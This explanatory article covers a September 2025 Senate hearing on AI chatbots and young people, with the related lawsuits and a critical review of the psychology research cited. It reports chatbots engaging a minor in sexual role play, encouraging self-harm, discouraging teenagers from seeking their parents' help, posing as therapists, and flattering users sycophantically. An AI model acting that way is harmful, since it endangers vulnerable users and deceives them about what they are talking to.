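# Mitch Prinstein's September 2025 Senate testimony on AI chatbots and young people

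## What was the hearing, and what did the three parents say?

On 16 September 2025 Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist speaking for the American Psychological Association (APA), told a US Senate subcommittee that AI chatbots take advantage of the way children and adolescents develop, and asked Congress to regulate them. The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism held the hearing, titled "Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots". Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired it, and Dick Durbin of Illinois was the senior Democrat. Three parents spoke before Prinstein. Two had lost sons to suicide and the third had a son in residential treatment, and all three were suing the companies whose chatbots the boys had used.

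An AI chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language, generating replies from patterns learned from an enormous body of text. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, which people use for tasks such as homework, coding and getting advice. An AI companion is a chatbot used as a friend, partner or confidant, often with an invented character. Character.AI, the service in two of the three parents' accounts, specialises in companions. Its users choose or create a character, perhaps one named after a singer or television figure, and the program replies in that role. Whether a chatbot is a companion often depends more on how it is used than on the software. Matthew Raine, one of the parents, said that his son began using ChatGPT for homework help and within months treated it as his closest companion.

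Prinstein appeared as the APA's chief of psychology strategy and integration. He had addressed the full Judiciary Committee on social media in February 2023, when he was the association's chief science officer, and he began by complaining that federal lawmakers had done little in the two years since. He based his statement on the APA's June 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents. APA health advisories summarise the research on a risk and give recommendations to the public, companies and lawmakers. His spoken points included talking toys for toddlers, the adolescent brain's sensitivity to social approval, and bots that pose as licensed psychologists. The fifth witness, Robbie Torney of the children's media nonprofit Common Sense Media, presented survey figures and the results of safety tests on chatbots.

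Nobody spoke for the companies. Hawley said that he had invited company representatives and had asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to come or send someone, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that the executives declined. Senator Marsha Blackburn twice read out her office telephone number for them and raised the possibility of a subpoena. The companies' absence matters for reading the testimony because, although the witnesses spoke under oath, the senators who questioned them agreed with them, and no one in the room contested a date, a quotation or a claim about cause. Readers who want the companies' side have to look to the court cases.

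### Jane Doe

The first witness was a mother of four from East Texas whom the record lists as Jane Doe. She had sued anonymously the previous autumn and was telling her story in public for the first time. Her son, who has autism, downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's app store listed it as suitable for ages 12 and up. She said he had been a sociable boy who would hug her while she cooked dinner, but within months he was having daily panic attacks. He stopped eating and washing, lost 20 pounds, and began to harm himself. The family had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and he had no social media accounts. By the time of the hearing he had spent six months in a treatment centre under constant monitoring. He is alive, although some coverage of the hearing says all three children died.

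Hawley displayed posters with screenshots of the boy's conversations, which document part of Doe's account. In one, a character that Doe identified as a bot of the singer Billie Eilish brought up self-harm as if confiding a secret and added, "I wanted you to know because I love you a lot." In another, the boy considered showing his parents what he had done to himself, and a chatbot discouraged him, saying they did not sound like people who would care. In a third, a chatbot blamed his parents for his self-harm. Doe also described sexual messages, some mimicking incest, and replies saying that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time.

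The screenshots show what the program wrote. Doe offered one piece of evidence, beyond a general account of decline, that it caused the boy's collapse. She said he had never harmed himself before, and when she found the conversations about six months later, the message that introduced the idea of self-harm dated from the same time as the first injuries she had noticed. That link is more specific than most parents could produce, but Doe, who had a claim in court, pieced it together afterward, and Character.AI was not there to respond.

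Much of her anger concerned what followed the lawsuit. The company argued that her son, at 15, had accepted a contract that sent disputes to arbitration, a private process without a judge or jury, and capped the company's liability at $100. She said the company forced the case into arbitration and then refused to take part. It also made her son give a deposition from inside the mental health institution, against the advice of the staff treating him. Hawley asked whether the company had "offered you 100 bucks", Doe said that was correct, and other senators repeated the figure as if it were an offer. But her opening statement describes the $100 as a limit on what the company could owe under the contract. The limit is arguably more troubling than an offer, since the same kind of clause could apply to any child who had clicked through the terms.

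Doe asked Congress for a comprehensive law on children's online safety, for safety tests and outside certification of AI products before release, and for families' right to bring their claims in open court. She said she was not against AI and compared the safeguards she wanted to seat belts.

### Megan Garcia

Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, Florida, was the mother whose example had persuaded Doe to sue. Her eldest son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI. Garcia testified that the bots engaged him in sexual role play, presented themselves as romantic partners, and sometimes claimed to be licensed psychotherapists. She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the bots never told him that he was talking to a machine and needed to talk to a person, and the platform had no way to alert an adult.

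Garcia quoted the exchange from Sewell's last night. He asked what the character would say if he could come home right now, and it replied, "Please do, my sweet king." Neither message mentions death. Garcia's interpretation depends on what came before, including earlier messages in which, she said, the character had urged him to come home to it, and on his death minutes later. A person who knew of his suicidal thoughts would have had good reason to take the question as a warning. A trial could have examined whether the designers should have made the software respond to such a warning.

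Through the lawsuit, Garcia learned that Sewell had written other messages in the minutes before his death. Her lawyers had read them and cited them in court filings, but she had not been allowed to see them because Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, claimed they were confidential trade secrets. She attached examples of the sexual messages to her written statement and said that an adult who had sent them to a child would be in prison.

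Garcia made the most far-reaching request of the three parents. She told Senator Katie Britt that chatbots in their current form are not safe for children and that companies should verify ages properly to keep out everyone under 18. Her proposal covers chatbots in general, including homework helpers, whereas Torney asked only for a ban on AI companions for minors. Garcia also wanted Congress to stop companies from testing products on children and to make them publish their own research on the risks. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether parents should have a right to know that their child is using a chatbot and that the conversations point to danger, Garcia said yes.

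### Matthew Raine

Matthew Raine and his wife Maria, of Orange County, California, lost their 16-year-old son Adam in April 2025. They had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. When they got into Adam's phone after his death, they were looking for cyberbullying or an online dare, but they found months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide.

Raine read out several ChatGPT replies about Adam's ties to his family. One said that Adam's brother had met only the version of Adam he was allowed to see, whereas ChatGPT had seen everything and was "still here, still listening, still your friend." When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions where his family would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it answered that he did not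 owe them his survival and offered to write a farewell note. Raine told Hawley he believed his son would be alive if ChatGPT had responded differently to Adam's wish to be found. No one can confirm this from the chat logs, but the exchange is hard to explain as a misunderstanding, because Adam described a way of getting help and ChatGPT advised against it.

Raine also gave a figure that the press repeated widely: over six months, he said, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. The count shows how far the subject took over the conversation, but it doesn't separate referrals to a suicide hotline from other mentions. Citing Raine's written statement, Klobuchar noted that ChatGPT had referred Adam to the hotline a number of times. The family's complaint, as she put it to Raine, was that when Adam ignored the referrals, the program kept talking and encouraging him.

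In his opening statement, Raine made one request: that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, guarantee that ChatGPT is safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model that Adam had used. He said OpenAI had squeezed months of safety tests on that model into one week to beat its competitors. Under questioning, he called parental controls "the very, very minimum", because he would not want a 20-year-old to be spoken to in that way either. His argument differs from Garcia's here, because an age limit would not protect a 20-year-old, and Raine wanted a program that refuses such conversations with anyone. He responded to the objection that this is technically too hard by saying that ChatGPT already shuts down talk of some politically sensitive topics. But he also asked, in answer to Klobuchar, why young people need AI companionship at all.

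Durbin asked the parents what they had noticed first, and they gave similar answers. Doe's son stopped leaving his room. Sewell lost interest in hiking, fishing and playing with his little brothers, and his grades fell. Adam, who used to talk with his father several evenings a week, avoided him for the last month or so, and Raine assumed his son was angry with him. Prinstein said some of these changes would be early signs of depression and a reason to see a licensed professional immediately. That possibility makes all three accounts harder to interpret. The chatbot could have caused the withdrawal from family, a depressed teenager could have withdrawn first and then turned to the chatbot, or each could have made the other worse. Accounts from three families who had already gone to court cannot show which of these is usual, or how often using a chatbot harms teenagers.

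### The lawsuits

Garcia sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024, alleging that the product's design caused her son Sewell's death. The defendants were Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had rehired both men. Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's output was speech that users have a First Amendment right to receive, and that the chatbot was a service, not a product.

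In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that she accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' First Amendment rights, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output is speech protected by the amendment. At the hearing, Garcia accurately said that the court had rejected the argument "so far". Lawyers disagree about the other half of the ruling, which concerned whether the chatbot was a product. According to the National Law Review, the court decided that it was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims because those claims concerned specific design features, while an article on Mondaq treats the question as still open. The ruling came before any evidence, at a stage when a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so it would not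 have settled whether the design was in fact defective.

No court will now decide that in Garcia's case. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The same defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported, and about a week later Character.AI and the families' lawyers issued a joint statement promising to work together on young people's safety. The Texas settlement very probably covers Doe's suit, which named the same defendants. The filings did not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). The settlements don't establish whether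 the defendants were at fault, and no jury will weigh the messages that Garcia was not allowed to read.

The Raines' case, by contrast, is still being fought. They sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025, three weeks before the hearing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. A central allegation is that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's messages were but did not end the conversation, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety. OpenAI first responded in a statement to Fortune (2025), offering its sympathies and saying it was reviewing the filing.

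OpenAI gave its full answer in November 2025, two months after the hearing, and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the full chats show that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. The company also argued that Adam had broken its terms of service on age and self-harm, and that under those terms users accept ChatGPT's output at their own risk. On its website, OpenAI (2025) accused the family of quoting the chats selectively and said it had given the transcripts to the court under seal. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lead lawyer, called the response disturbing. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, he said it ignored the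 rush to release GPT-4o and two changes OpenAI had made to its written rules for the model's behaviour, which he said required ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm.

The Raines and OpenAI disagree less about what the logs contain than their language suggests. Both accept that ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam to the hotline, and OpenAI says the quoted passages lack context but does not claim the family invented them. They dispute what caused his death. If Adam was already at risk before he used ChatGPT, OpenAI can argue that he would have died anyway. The Raines can answer that the design had to work for vulnerable users in particular, and that a hundred referrals do not excuse the replies in between.

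On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy joined the case with eleven other suits against OpenAI, in the order published as San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported joining the cases, and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until a single trial judge could take them over. The families who had asked for the cases to be joined pointed to chatbot features that the complaints have in common: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, constant availability, and sycophancy, meaning a tendency to agree with and flatter the user. Several of the plaintiffs are adults or the families of adults, which somewhat supports Raine's point about the 20-year-old.

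By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newer plaintiffs is Charbel Habib of Rabieh, Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026, seven months after the hearing. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families don't yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible at all.

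Much depends on whether a chatbot is a product, the question that Character.AI had raised in Florida. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". If the court agrees, the families cannot use strict product liability, which would require them to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the company was careless. Even if ChatGPT counts as a product, the defect may be hard to identify. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, as saying that no engineer writes a chatbot's individual sentences and that nobody can say precisely why it produces one word rather than another. The families respond by focusing on decisions that people at OpenAI did make, such as what the program remembers, how warm its replies are, and whether it ends a conversation about suicide.

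## Why did Prinstein say that children's brains are vulnerable to chatbots?

The parents described what had happened to three boys, and Prinstein explained why chatbots might endanger young people in general. He started with how the brain develops, focusing on adolescents' desire for approval and, separately, on the bond between children up to the age of six and the adults who raise them.

In the written statement that the Senate Judiciary Committee published, the argument about adolescents runs roughly like this:

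1. At puberty, the regions deep in the brain that respond to attention and approval mature quickly.
2. The prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that restrains impulses and weighs risks, does not finish maturing until the mid-20s.
3. In the years between, adolescents seek approval with "all gas pedal and weak brakes". Prinstein calls this a neurodevelopmental mismatch.
4. Chatbots supply agreement and praise at any hour, so teenagers stay with them longer than is good for them.
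5. AI systems designed for adults are therefore unfit for young people, who need safeguards suited to their stage of development.

Prinstein's account of the brain comes from his 2023 testimony. His claim that chatbots exploit the same weakness was new, and it has the least evidence behind it.

### From likes to flattery

To support his claim that the brain's reward regions mature early, Prinstein cites an experiment with Instagram. For *The Power of the Like in Adolescence* (2016), Sherman, Payton and colleagues asked 34 teenagers aged 13 to 18 to submit photographs from their own accounts. Each teenager then lay in a brain scanner and looked through a feed of 148 pictures, pressing one button to like a picture and another to move on. The teenagers believed that about 50 others their age had already seen the feed, but the researchers had made up the number of likes under every picture. The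 researchers showed each stock picture with many likes to half the teenagers and with few to the rest, so the picture's quality could not explain any difference between the two groups' responses.

The teenagers more often liked pictures that seemed popular. When their own photographs appeared with many likes instead of few, the 32 usable scans showed more activity in several brain regions, including the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the reward circuitry.

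This is decent evidence that teenagers find their peers' approval rewarding. It can't show when the reward regions mature, because the researchers scanned each teenager once and included no younger children or adults. They took the point about puberty from earlier research, and they left open whether the response is stronger in adolescence than later.

*Peer Influence Via Instagram* (Sherman, Greenfield and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up study, partly answered the question by comparing the high-school pupils with 27 university students, whose average age was 19.9. The students' reward regions responded to likes on their own photographs about as strongly as the pupils' did. The response grew with age among the pupils but not among the students, so it may rise through the teenage years and then level off. However, the groups were small enough to hide a modest difference, and nobody was older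 than 21. When participants looked at pictures of drinking, smoking and other risky behaviour, activity in regions involved in self-control dropped in the pupils but not in the students. This evidence suggests that younger teenagers differ from 20-year-olds more in self-control than in their response to rewards.

Applying these scans to chatbots requires two further assumptions. The first is that praise from a program affects teenagers in the same way as praise from other teenagers. The participants thought that real people their own age had liked their photographs, and Prinstein describes a craving for feedback from peers. A companion chatbot that plays a flirtatious 17-year-old might well set off a similar response, but it is less clear that a homework helper would. The second is that constant praise keeps its appeal. The researchers compared responses to many likes and to few, and a chatbot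 that approves of nearly everything offers no such contrast.

Prinstein was less cautious in the hearing room. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he told Durbin that positive feedback produces "a dopamine response" to which adolescents are hypersensitive. The brain scans in the Instagram experiments measured blood flow, not dopamine. He also cites no measurement of time spent to support his claim that flattery keeps teenagers talking for as long as possible. The closest evidence is an earlier finding, which Sherman and colleagues mention, that people whose reward regions respond more to positive social feedback use social media more intensely. That finding is only a correlation, and it concerns social media rather than chatbots.

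The response probably also differs from one teenager to another. According to *Neural Reactivity to Social Reward*, a paper on social media and teenagers' moods, adolescents vary in how sensitive they are to feedback from peers, which may leave some more open than others to both the harms and the benefits of social media.

Prinstein's evidence for the flattery itself is more direct. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 3,027 requests for personal advice to eight language models, the programs that generate a chatbot's replies, and compared the replies with advice that people had written. The models offered emotional reassurance in 76 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent for people. They accepted the assumptions built into a question 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people.

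The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. When the forum had judged the writer to be at fault, the models still took the writer's side in 42 percent of cases on average. One writer had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins. GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine used, called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

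Chatbots do flatter users, though Prinstein overstated how much when he told the senators that they are designed to agree with users "about almost everything". Overall, the models faulted the blameworthy writers more often than they excused them, but the share excused ranged from 18 percent for a Gemini model to 65 percent for one of Meta's Llama models. His word "designed" has some support. Developers train models on data sets that record which of two replies a rater preferred, and Cheng and colleagues found more reassurance and hedging in the preferred replies. Training on these preferences can produce a chatbot that flatters users even if no one intended it to.

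The written statement also cites this paper for the claim that chatbots are "disproportionally powerful for teens". The paper can't support that claim because it examined chatbot replies and involved no users. Neither the Instagram experiment nor the sycophancy study tested adolescents using chatbots. Prinstein inferred the combined effect from separate findings about teenagers and chatbots.

The finding about software has held up. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, pointed out that most tests use the version of a model that developers reach through code, while the public uses apps and websites. They put the same disputes to both versions of four chatbots. Counting four kinds of sycophancy together, the public versions were sycophantic in 57 percent of cases for Gemini, 61 percent for DeepSeek, 64 percent for Claude and 82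 percent for ChatGPT. Except for DeepSeek, each chatbot's public version was more sycophantic than its developer version, so earlier tests may well have understated how much sycophancy teenagers encounter on their phones.

One of their tests presented the same quarrel from each side in turn and counted how often a chatbot told both parties they were right. DeepSeek's public version did so 43 percent of the time. The pooled figures also count a sympathetic tone, but telling both sides they are right is harder to excuse as good manners. Still, each test was a single question in a fresh conversation, while the parents' accounts involved months of messages.

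### Weak brakes, and the age of 25

Psychologists usually call the mismatch the dual systems model. Strang, Chein and Steinberg (2013), in *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking*, describe it as a combination of heightened sensitivity to reward and immature impulse control, which depend on two brain systems that develop on different timetables. Researchers built the model to explain why teenagers take risks. Prinstein extends it to time spent with a flattering chatbot. This is not an unreasonable extension, since *Shared and Unique Patterns of Dysregulated Dual Systems* applies the same model to adolescents who cannot control their video gaming.

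Some of the better evidence for the model concerns alcohol. *Socioemotional and Executive Control Mismatch in Adolescence and Risks for Initiating Drinking* draws on nine years of brain scans and tests of the same young people. Those with a more reactive emotional system, which seemed to overwhelm their self-control, had a higher risk of starting to drink heavily. Repeated scans give stronger evidence than a single round would, but the finding is still an association.

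*Social Influence in Adolescent Decision-Making*, however, sorts explanations of how other people influence teenagers into three families, one of which is the mismatch model, and finds them equally well supported. Another holds that adolescents are especially motivated by social life, and the third that company distracts them while their self-control is still developing. If teenagers care most about their standing among real peers, a chatbot's compliments should influence them less than Prinstein fears, but if any kind of reward motivates them, he has more reason to worry.

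*Multiple dimensions of reward-sensitivity and cognitive control relate to psychopathology* notes that researchers also disagree about whether the effects of reward sensitivity and poor control add up or make each other worse. *Adolescent Emotional Maturation through Divergent Models of Brain Organization* reports that the model's defenders concede that it oversimplifies the brain but maintain that it explains behaviour such as risk-taking. That is a reasonable defence of a rough model, but it leaves open how widely the model applies.

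The claim about the mid-20s has weaker support. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four data sets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. The 17 tasks tested abilities such as holding back a response, keeping information in mind and planning. Performance improved quickly from age 10 to 15 and more slowly until 18, then settled at adult levels between 18 and 20.

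Studying the brain's wiring gives a different answer again. In *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025) used scans from 4,216 people between birth and the age of 90 to look for the ages at which the organisation of the brain's connections changes course. They found turning points at around 9, 32, 66 and 83, but not at 25. McGill Office for Science and Society's *Is 25 Really the Magic Number?* calls the popular belief about that age more myth than fact.

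Prinstein could reply that the tasks measure self-control in a quiet setting, and that a teenager alone at midnight with an affectionate chatbot faces a harder test. Parts of the brain may also keep changing after performance on such tasks has levelled off. But if so, the mid-20s figure is about brain tissue, and a lawmaker can't infer from it how well a 22-year-old can put down a phone.

This matters for legislation because Prinstein counts roughly the years from 10 to 25 as adolescence, while most proposed laws stop at 18, the age that Garcia and Torney also named. Taken literally, his argument implies that those laws would leave vulnerable people aged 18 to 25 unprotected. The research on self-control supports stopping at 18 better than his testimony does. So do the standard versions of the mismatch model, which put the greatest vulnerability between 14 and 17, according to *On Imbalance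 of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk*.

Some neuroscientists object more to the tone than to the dates. In the Center for Health Journalism's *This neuroscientist wants to change the story you've been told* (2026), the UCLA psychologist Galván argues against treating the teenage years as a disorder and describes the brain's long period of flexibility as a time of growth. Prinstein would probably agree with much of this, since his statement calls adolescence a time of "extraordinary opportunity" as well as vulnerability, although the metaphor of the car with bad brakes conveys only the vulnerability.

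Prinstein's conclusion may not depend on the neuroscience. A psychologist who sat on the APA's expert panel argues in Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* that companies tend to build products for adults and try to make them safe for teenagers years later. That is a good reason to design separately for teenagers, whether or not the prefrontal cortex is still developing at 25. The same psychologist says of the effects on teenagers, "We are still learning", and expects both benefits and harms, depending on design and use. Prinstein argues that decades of research on development justify acting before long-term studies of chatbots exist.

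### Toddlers and talking toys

In his argument about children up to six, which has little to do with impulse control, Prinstein asked the senators to imagine a teddy bear that knows a child's name, answers any question and tells the child how to behave. He added in writing that the friendship would last only while the parents paid for the subscription.

Prinstein tried to show that this is already common, but he misdescribed his evidence. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "almost half of young children are interacting with AI daily". He makes the same claim on one page of his written statement, citing a 2024 survey by the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. On the next page, he writes that almost half use AI *voice assistants* daily and almost a quarter use AI in learning and play. The narrower version is very probably right, since the survey's title lists voice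 assistants and generative AI separately. Using a voice assistant may only mean asking a speaker to play a song, which is different from confiding in a chatbot. His forecast that the AI toy industry will reach $106 billion within a decade has a similar flaw, because the market reports behind it cover "smart toys", a broader category.

The concerns come largely from a meeting of experts that Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital organised. The most basic one is about attachment, the deep emotional tie between a small child and a caregiver. Prinstein says that early brain growth depends on subtle responses from other people, spoken and unspoken, which chatbots cannot adequately imitate. Many psychological theories treat attachment as the basis for later relationships and for coping with stress. He concludes that a bot that interferes with it would have "unknown, but likely damaging consequences".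 The research he cites supports the importance of caregivers. Whether a talking bear interferes with attachment is a separate question, and the answer presumably depends on whether the child would otherwise have spent that time with a parent or playing alone.

Small children are also still learning to tell fantasy from reality. They readily treat objects as alive, and Prinstein argues that a toy that answers and simulates sympathy is far more convincing than a cartoon character. A child may then form a parasocial relationship with it, a bond that the toy cannot return. The Senate Judiciary Committee's copy of his statement cites relevant experiments. In one, five-year-olds who had interacted with a social robot cared about their reputation with it. In another, from 2018, a talking toy influenced children's moral judgments. These results make his worry plausible for children near the top of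 the age range. They provide little evidence about infants, and the 2018 experiment predates ChatGPT.

His point about learning concerns what teachers call scaffolding, in which an adult gives a child a lot of help at first and withdraws it as the child succeeds. Prinstein says that the makers of chatbot toys have not built them to work this way. He contrasts them with *Sesame Street* and *Blue's Clues*, whose producers planned around child development and whose approach has research behind it. The comparison suggests that the problem is how companies make the toys, and Prinstein writes that AI for toddlers could offer unique opportunities to learn if its makers had children's well-being in mind. He adds that guidelines for the industry pay least attention to teaching children that an AI system can be wrong.

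Prinstein thinks it highly likely that a mistreated child would tell a lifelike toy about the abuse or ask it for help. A teacher who heard the same thing would be expected to act. He says few toy makers have adequately considered what their product should do, and it is unclear who would receive the information or how anyone would make sure the child was safe.

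## Does attachment to a chatbot harm young people?

A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond, classically a television viewer's attachment to a presenter who does not know the viewer exists. A chatbot cannot return affection either, but it answers and asks questions, so users can more easily mistake the bond for a mutual one. Scientific American reported that in a Stanford University study of students who used the companion app Replika, 90 percent thought it "humanlike".

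In the written statement that the Senate Judiciary Committee published, Prinstein uses the word "parasocial" when discussing young children and AI toys. When he turns to adolescents, he writes about dependency, flattery and deception. One of his examples is a chatbot that tells a teenager its own parents are calling it to dinner and asks the teenager to come back in 30 minutes. Most of his case, though, concerns lost practice with people, and it would hold even if every teenager knew the companion was software.

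Prinstein writes that every hour adolescents spend with a chatbot is an hour they are not developing social skills with other people, which researchers call displacement. He adds that talking to chatbots is poor practice because they are "frictionless". They agree and flatter, while arguments and misunderstandings with friends teach empathy, compromise and resilience. He also describes a cycle in which teenagers with weak social skills are rejected, retreat to the "safety" of a bot, miss the practice they needed, and face more rejection.

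### Time, friction and friendship

An hour with a chatbot reduces a teenager's social practice only if the teenager would otherwise have spent it with people. Most children also seem to spend very little time with chatbots. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and her colleagues used a parental monitoring app to track the devices of 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. About 32 percent used a generative AI app, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *GenAI use among US youth shows wide variation* (2026). Those users averaged 2.37 minutes a day, but a few heavy users raised the average, and the median was 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds.

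The child who used these apps most spent nearly three hours a day on them. Displacement is a serious possibility for such heavy users, and Maheux lists it among the potential risks in Contemporary Pediatrics' *Anne Maheux, PhD, discusses trends in youth adoption of generative AI* (2026). The figures probably understate use today, since they are more than a year old and come from families that chose to monitor their children's devices.

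Prinstein cites long-term research on friendship to show what is at stake. He writes that adolescents who get on well with their peers are less likely to suffer anxiety, depression or substance abuse over the next forty years. As adults, they also tend to earn more, have happier romantic relationships, be better parents, have fewer diseases and live longer. His sources are a review he co-wrote and his own popular book on the subject.

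These are longitudinal studies, which measure the same people repeatedly, so they can show that the friendships came before the salaries. They can't rule out that something else, such as a calm temperament, good health or a stable home, helped a teenager make friends and later helped the same person keep a job. The studies also measure how well teenagers got on with their peers, not how many hours they spent together. Anyone followed for forty years after adolescence was a teenager by the mid-1980s, long before today's chatbots. To apply this research to chatbots, Prinstein would need evidence that using them makes teenagers get on less well with their peers.

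He has little direct evidence about friction either. His source is a 2014 handbook chapter on how people learn to resolve conflicts, which supports the value of disagreement but predates today's AI companions. A chatbot could also help a shy teenager rehearse a hard conversation, though much presumably depends on whether the teenager then has that conversation with a person. Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) reports that researchers writing in The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health see potential benefits for emotional development in immediate, nonjudgmental guidance, as well as a risk to how teenagers learn to handle relationships.

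### Checking Prinstein's sources

Prinstein writes that cross-sectional research with adolescents "consistently" links using AI for companionship with greater loneliness and worse mental health. Cross-sectional studies measure people once, so they can't show whether the AI use or the problems came first. His footnote cites a single unpublished manuscript, and its title concerns young adults.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Lives of Young Adults* (Maheux, Maes and Buck, 2026), published in the *Journal of Adolescent Health* after the testimony, found that people who used AI for social and emotional support had more depression and anxiety. Among men, this use was also linked to loneliness. People who used AI for learning and exploration were less depressed, anxious and lonely. These findings are more mixed than Prinstein's account, and one study of young adults cannot show what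 research on adolescents consistently finds.

Later surveys of children have nonetheless found much the same pattern that Prinstein described. Researchers in Ontario surveyed 39,761 pupils in grades 4 to 12 between May 2025 and March 2026 and found that one in five had used AI for emotional needs. Pupils who relied on it for support or personal advice were significantly more likely to have serious emotional problems and to feel isolated, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*.

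The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found something similar among 5,500 American pupils aged 9 to 17. Those who turned to AI when distressed reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Kayla Anderson, who leads the charity's research, said the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to distress or whether distressed pupils are more likely to turn to AI. So Prinstein was probably right about the association, though he cited weak evidence.

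His claim about trust has weaker support. He writes, in bold type, that "emerging research" suggests children and adolescents are more likely to confide in AI than in trusted adults, and more likely to trust what it tells them than what their parents and teachers say. He cites a longitudinal study of adolescents' social media use and mental health, and a set of recommendations for parents and early childhood educators. Neither title mentions AI or trust. He cites a Common Sense Media report whose title does mention trust in AI companions in his next footnote, but that footnote supports a different point.

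The claim may still be true of some teenagers, but to test it, researchers would need to ask the same young people how much they trust each source. Several surveys now show that teenagers keep their chatbot use private, but this doesn't settle the question, because a teenager may hide a habit from a parent and still believe the parent over the chatbot.

Prinstein also writes that companionship apps account for more than 40 percent of the AI apps children use, a figure that Senator Katie Britt restated loosely at the hearing. The figure is a share of app titles, not of children or their time, and it comes from the monitoring study that Maheux led. In that study, at least ten children had used each of 17 AI apps, and companies marketed seven of the 17, or 41 percent, for companionship. An app with ten users therefore counts as much as ChatGPT, which had 1,632.

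Children's messages give a better idea of how they use the apps. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (2026), Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues analysed the messages that 3,363 young people typed into AI apps between January and September 2025. They grouped each person's messages by app and day, then used a language model, with human checks, to label the themes in each group, which could have several.

| Theme | Share of days |
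|---|---|
| Use as a tool, such as for homework | 62 percent |
| Sexual role play | 15 percent |
| Violence | 15 percent |
| General role play | 9 percent |
| Romantic role play | 8 percent |
| Friend-like conversation | 6 percent |

Ordinary friendship with a chatbot was fairly rare in this sample. The sexual and violent material is more worrying, because it was relatively more common among the younger users and they typed more on days when their conversations involved it. The researchers saw only the children's side of the conversations and left out chatbots built into apps with another main purpose, such as Snapchat.

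### Do companions make people lonelier?

An experiment can address this question better than a survey, because researchers decide at random who talks to a chatbot. The trial closest to Prinstein's concerns involved 296 students in their first semester of university, most of whom he would count as adolescents. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a drop of about nine percent. The chatbot did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness.

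This result supports the idea behind displacement, since students who talked to the chatbot missed a benefit they could have had from talking to a stranger. It does not show that the chatbot harmed them, and two weeks is too short to test whether someone loses social skills.

In another trial, 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either using a companion chatbot or playing word games. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People with a stronger desire to connect tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported more effects on their relationships with family and friends. The chatbot could therefore have affected people differently despite no significant overall effect.

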